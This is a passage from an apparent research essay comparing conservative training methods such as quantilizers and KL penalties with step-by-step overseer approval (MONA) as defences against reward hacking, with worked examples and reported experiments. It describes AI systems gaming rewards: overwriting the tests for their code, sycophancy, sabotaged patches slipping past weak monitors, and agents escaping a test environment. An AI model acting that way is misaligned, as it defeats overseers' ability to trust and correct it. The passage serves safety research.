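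## What conservatism and approval each cost

Each method gives up some good actions and needs some work from people, but the amounts and kinds differ a great deal.

| Method | What people supply | Failure it limits | What defeats it | Good actions lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking actions | A list, a rule or labelled examples | Harms known in advance | An unforeseen harm or a wrong model | Anything not permitted |
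| Staying near recorded data | Demonstrations, usually with rewards | Overrated untried actions | A reward hack in the record | Anything unlike the record |
| KL or chi-squared penalty | A base policy and a penalty weight | Overoptimising the proxy reward | A weak penalty and a base policy that sometimes does harm | Rare good actions |
| Quantilizing | A base policy and a fraction q | Large increases in the base policy's harm | Many choices in a row | Actions the base policy never takes |
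| Planning for the worst case | Several models, and often a mentor | Unprecedented or disputed harms | An error that all the models share | New actions that any plausible model condemns |
| Asking when unsure | Answers on request | Mistakes in unfamiliar situations | A situation that wrongly looks familiar | In pure imitation, anything beyond the mentor |
| Approval of each step | A rating of every training step | Multi-step reward hacks | An overseer with a consistent blind spot | Plans whose merit the overseer can't see |

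### How much work the overseer does

A list of permitted actions is hard to write for a general-purpose agent, even though it seems to require the least work. Farquhar and colleagues accept that such limits suit well-understood jobs, such as managing the workload of a data centre. For an agent that uses a computer, such a limit might be a ban on permanently deleting files. But there are usually many ways to get the same result. An agent that can't delete a file could still overwrite it with zeros, or encrypt it and discard the key. A ban on overwriting would prevent the first of these, but it would also stop the agent from saving changes to a document.

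A mentor needs less foresight than a person who blocks actions. As Ebtekar and Cohen point out, the mentor only has to know a safe action, whereas the person blocking has to recognise every catastrophic one. For example, most drivers can get home safely, but few could judge every manoeuvre a stunt driver might propose.

But mentors may have to act for a very long time. Under the schedule in Ebtekar and Cohen's theorem, with a discount factor of 0.99, each random handover to a mentor lasts about 230 steps by the millionth step, and the agent acts alone for only about 100 steps between handovers, so mentors still make about 70% of the decisions. After a billion steps, their share is about 26%. An agent that cares less about the distant future needs shorter handovers. With a discount factor of 0.9, the mentors' share after a million steps is about 19%.

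With MONA, an overseer rates every step during training but isn't needed afterwards. Lindner told Filan that training on one step at a time saves some computation, though producing the approval probably takes more resources than this saves. In some of the team's experiments, the ratings also led agents quickly to good first steps, so they needed less trial and error.

### Results for the five actions

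This table lists the true values from the five-action example. Each method appears with a setting that suits it and, if there is one, a setting that doesn't.

| Method | Better setting | True value | Worse setting | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the base policy | None to choose | 1.467 | | |
| List of permitted actions | A and B | 2 | A only | 1 |
| Probability floor | 5% | 3 | 0.1% | −30 |
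| CQL | α = 0.1 | 3 | α = 0.01 | −30 |
| KL penalty | λ = 3 | 1.53 | λ = 0.5 | −21.14 |
| Chi-squared penalty | Recommended weight | 2.07 | Weight of zero, from a sample without D | −30 |
| Quantilizer | q = 0.1 | 2.67 | q = 0.01 | −0.30 |
| Best-of-n | n = 10 | 2.32 | n = 100 | −0.14 |
| Penalty adjusted after each step, 5% harm target | Judges penalise D heavily | 3.25 | Judges barely notice D | −0.55 |
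| Lowest of two reward models | Models disagree about D | 3 | Both rate D at 6 | −30 |
| Approval | Overseer sees D's harm | 5 | Overseer thinks D harmless | −30 |

An agent that only takes actions the base policy might take can't get more than 3, because it never takes E, the good untried action. Approval can reach 5, but it also ties for the worst result in the table.

The risk of relying on approval depends on the kind of mistake the overseer makes. Training averages the ratings, so if the overseer overlooks the harm in D at random half the time, D still gets an average approval of −18 and a total of −12, and the agent chooses E. It would choose D only if the overseer missed the harm more than 97% of the time. Averaging doesn't help if the overseer has a consistent blind spot. If the designer thinks the chance of such a blind spot is 5.7%, the expected value of using approval is about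 3, the same as with the 5% floor. If D were worth −1,000, the break-even chance would be only 0.2%. These numbers are invented, but the worse the possible disaster, the more confidence a designer needs in the overseer.

The overseer must also recognise what is good about E. If they mark E down by more than 2 because it is unfamiliar, the agent takes C and gets 3.

### Which method performs best

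In their June 2025 interview, Filan ranked the methods by how capable an agent each would produce. Most of the conservative methods ranked lowest, with MONA above them, then quantilizers, then unrestricted optimisation. One of the conservative agents Filan had in mind resembles Ebtekar and Cohen's, since a history of high rewards makes it avoid the risk of trying anything new.

Lindner agreed that MONA can probably outperform conservative methods. A conservative agent optimises the same reward as an ordinary one, but less, whereas approval adds the overseer's foresight, so the agent can still work towards distant goals. This argument is good if the overseer's foresight is. In the camera task, Farquhar and colleagues tested an agent without approval. It had to look further ahead before it could do the task, but it avoided the reward hack better than an agent with very noisy approval did.

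The proven guarantees are more similar than the ranking suggests. MONA with suitable approval at least matches an expert, and Ebtekar and Cohen's agent almost always does nearly as well as its best mentor or better. Both guarantees are about the reward the agent receives, which may be the wrong reward.

Farquhar and colleagues describe MONA as a one-step improvement on the expert and imitation as a zero-step improvement. One step can make a large difference. Suppose a courier passes ten junctions and takes the slower road at half of them, losing a minute each time. An agent rated by the courier's expected arrival time learns to take the faster road at every junction and saves five minutes on average.

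Suppose a ferry would save another 20 minutes, but the agent must first make a two-minute detour to buy a ticket, and the courier never takes the ferry. If approval is calculated as though the courier takes over after each step, buying a ticket counts as a two-minute loss, so the agent never learns to do it. MONA fails to learn the ferry route for the same reason it avoids multi-step reward hacks, whose early steps also help only later.

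Filan ranked quantilizers above MONA but thought they need stronger assumptions and are harder to set up, since nobody knows whether the top 1% of outcomes consists of excellent work or reward hacks. The ranking may partly reflect Filan's description of a quantilizer as an agent that aims for roughly the 90th percentile of the reward it could possibly get. Taylor instead defines the percentile over the actions of a base policy. If the base policy is human behaviour, a quantilizer can't do anything that a person would never do, while MONA can. Filan's ranking is more plausible when the base policy is already very capable.

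Lindner thought neither approach was clearly better, because designers can tune both to be safer or more capable, and wanted an experiment to compare them. Filan also conceded that a quantilizer with the right setting would probably perform about as well as MONA.

The settings give different kinds of assurance, though. A quantilizer's limit on the expected harm of a single choice holds even if no one can recognise that harm. MONA has no such limit, and Lindner recommends finding a safe step length by analysing possible threats and testing the overseer.

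Farquhar and colleagues object that a quantilizer's fraction and base policy are hard to choose, and that KL divergence doesn't directly measure how dangerous a policy is, how hard it is to supervise, or how surprising it would be. The silent teacher, which made conversations worse within a small KL budget, supports their point about KL. But the number of steps MONA looks ahead doesn't directly measure danger either.

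### Whether judging is easier than finding

MONA's advantage over imitation depends on the overseer recognising good steps that they wouldn't have thought of. As evidence, Lindner cited personal experience of advising students. Lindner finds it much easier to judge a research proposal than to write one, and quite often sees a great idea that Lindner wouldn't have had. An agent trained on such feedback might therefore become a much better researcher than the person giving it.

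Students' proposals are a mild test of a reviewer's ability to catch flaws, because students haven't practised on their adviser's reactions millions of times. Suppose a reviewer accepts every sound proposal and 10% of flawed ones. If 5% of proposals are flawed, about 0.5% of accepted proposals will be flawed. But an agent trained to win acceptance can learn to write flawed proposals that the reviewer accepts, which could make that share far higher.

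Recognising merit is also a different skill from recognising harm. Lindner's example is about recognising merit, which determines how much capability is lost by requiring approval. The evidence on recognising harm is less encouraging. Reviewers of Claude Code's commands stopped fewer than one in seven dangerous ones, and the weaker model that judged patches for Overman and Bayati could barely distinguish sabotaged patches from clean ones. A rested expert might do much better than either. MONA also requires less than full detection, since the first step of a reward hack only has to look slightly worse than an honest alternative.

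### Move 37 and a proposed experiment

Go is convenient for studying a move's merit alone because the game's reward is exactly right. Farquhar and colleagues write that a move like AlphaGo's move 37 would be difficult or impossible to achieve with MONA, since the foresight behind it surprised people.

Filan, who follows computer Go, doubts that this is a good example. Lee Sedol was away from the board when AlphaGo played the move. When he returned, he thought hard about it and didn't treat it as a blunder. Commentators found the move unusual but seemed to understand it once they saw it. Filan suspects that a 5-dan amateur, who is good but much weaker than a professional, would have rated it poorly, while a top player of the time might have rated it highly. Lindner added that a team of experts could debate such a move before rating it.

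Even so, MONA picks the action with the highest rating, so the overseer has to prefer the move to every alternative, not just find it acceptable. If an expert gives move 37 a 50% chance of winning and a conventional move 52%, the agent plays the conventional move every time. Filan acknowledged that observers didn't see why move 37 was necessarily the best move.

Conservative methods would also tend to miss such a move. Suppose the base policy plays it once in 10,000 times. A 5% floor rules it out, and a 0.1-quantilizer plays it at most once in 1,000 times. A KL-penalised agent can play it more often, but only if the penalty is weak. If a win is worth 1 and the move raises the chance of winning by five percentage points, the penalty weight must be about 0.005 for the agent to play it half the time. In a task with a flawed reward, an agent with that weight would also make a mistake half the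 time if the base policy made it once in 10,000 times and the reward overrated it by 0.05.

Filan considers Go openings a better example of moves that people misjudge. Programs overturned parts of opening theory with moves that looked bad to people. A person can often see why such a move works by playing the position forward about ten moves, out of about 200 in a typical game. An overseer who looks a little way ahead could therefore approve many moves that they would reject at first glance.

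To measure how much approval limits an agent's performance, Filan proposed training a Go agent with approval from an existing program about as strong as a 5-dan amateur. The approval would be the program's estimate of the chance of winning, and the researchers would see how far the agent surpassed the program. In another version, the amateur program would look some moves ahead before giving its rating. Lindner liked the proposal and expected that, with good approval, the agent might play well above human level, though it would miss some exceptionally good moves. Open-source versions of AlphaGo exist, and Filan thought a graduate student could run the experiment, perhaps with donated computing power. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

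The experiment would measure only how much capability is lost, and the researchers would have to keep the amateur program fixed. If they replaced it with the improved agent and repeated the training, each round could build on the last until the agent approached perfect play. In a task with a flawed reward, repeating the training this way could lead the agent back to the reward hack, because each new overseer would value the steps that the previous one had learned to exploit.

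### What researchers have compared so far

As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to compare MONA with a quantilizer, a KL penalty or any other conservative method on the same task. Heath compared different kinds of approval but did not include a conservative method.

Developers have had little reason to run such a test. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first, because people could probably still detect and fix reward hacks before they did catastrophic harm. They made an exception for cases where even a low rate of disguised failures is unacceptable. They compared training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. The escape of OpenAI's agents from their test environment in July 2026 makes it look less safe to assume that people will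 catch reward hacks in time.

The closest recent experiments test monitors. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* introduces two environments in which a small language model, Qwen3-4B, learns to cheat. In one it can overwrite the tests for its code, and in the other it earns part of its reward for sycophancy in medical conversations. The paper compares three kinds of remedy, one of which penalises answers that a monitor flags.

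*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) compares penalties with screening, which leaves flagged answers out of the reward-based update. The standard penalty equals the reward for a correct answer, so a flagged cheating answer gains nothing. The researchers set the monitor's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of honest answers in a validation set, which roughly indicates how much good behaviour the penalty discourages. They kept the KL penalty on screened answers to make the runs comparable, so the screening comparison doesn't show whether a monitor works better than a KL penalty.

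*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) provides some direct evidence that a KL penalty can hurt performance. The researchers trained the language model Llama2-7B on an ordinary reward model and used a detector of reward hacking to decide when to stop. GPT-4 judged this model better than one trained with a KL penalty, and the researchers attribute the difference to the penalty restricting what the model could learn. Stopping early is also conservative in a sense, because it limits how far the model moves from its starting point, but it depends on a detector that works.

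### Combining conservatism with approval

Lindner suggested that designers could combine conservatism with approval. The agent would be conservative about the reward it can't trust, and approval would supply the foresight it loses by being conservative.

The five actions show how this could help. Suppose an attentive overseer gives approvals of −36 to D and 3 to E, while an inattentive one gives every action zero. The last row uses the two reward models that disagreed about D and E.

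| Agent | True value, attentive overseer | True value, inattentive overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises proxy reward plus approval | 5 | −30 |
| 0.1-quantilizer, no approval | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| 0.1-quantilizer, ranks by proxy reward plus approval | 2.99 | 2.67 |
| 5% floor, then maximises proxy reward plus approval | 3 | 3 |
| Maximises the lowest of two reward models plus approval | 5 | 3 |

Adding approval to the quantilizer helps only a little, because it still can't take E. The agent in the last row comes closest to Lindner's suggestion. It takes E with an attentive overseer and falls back on C with an inattentive one. It takes D only if both reward models overrate D and the overseer misses the harm. If the reward models' shared error and the overseer's miss each had a 5% chance and were independent, they would coincide once in 400 cases. They probably wouldn't be independent, because reward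 models usually learn from human ratings, and the overseer may miss the same harms as the people who gave those ratings.

Ordinary RLHF already combines approval and conservatism in a simple form, since most implementations as of 2026 still include a KL penalty, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Sycophancy can get past both protections because people often approve of flattery, and the KL penalty does little to discourage it if the base model already flatters users fairly often.
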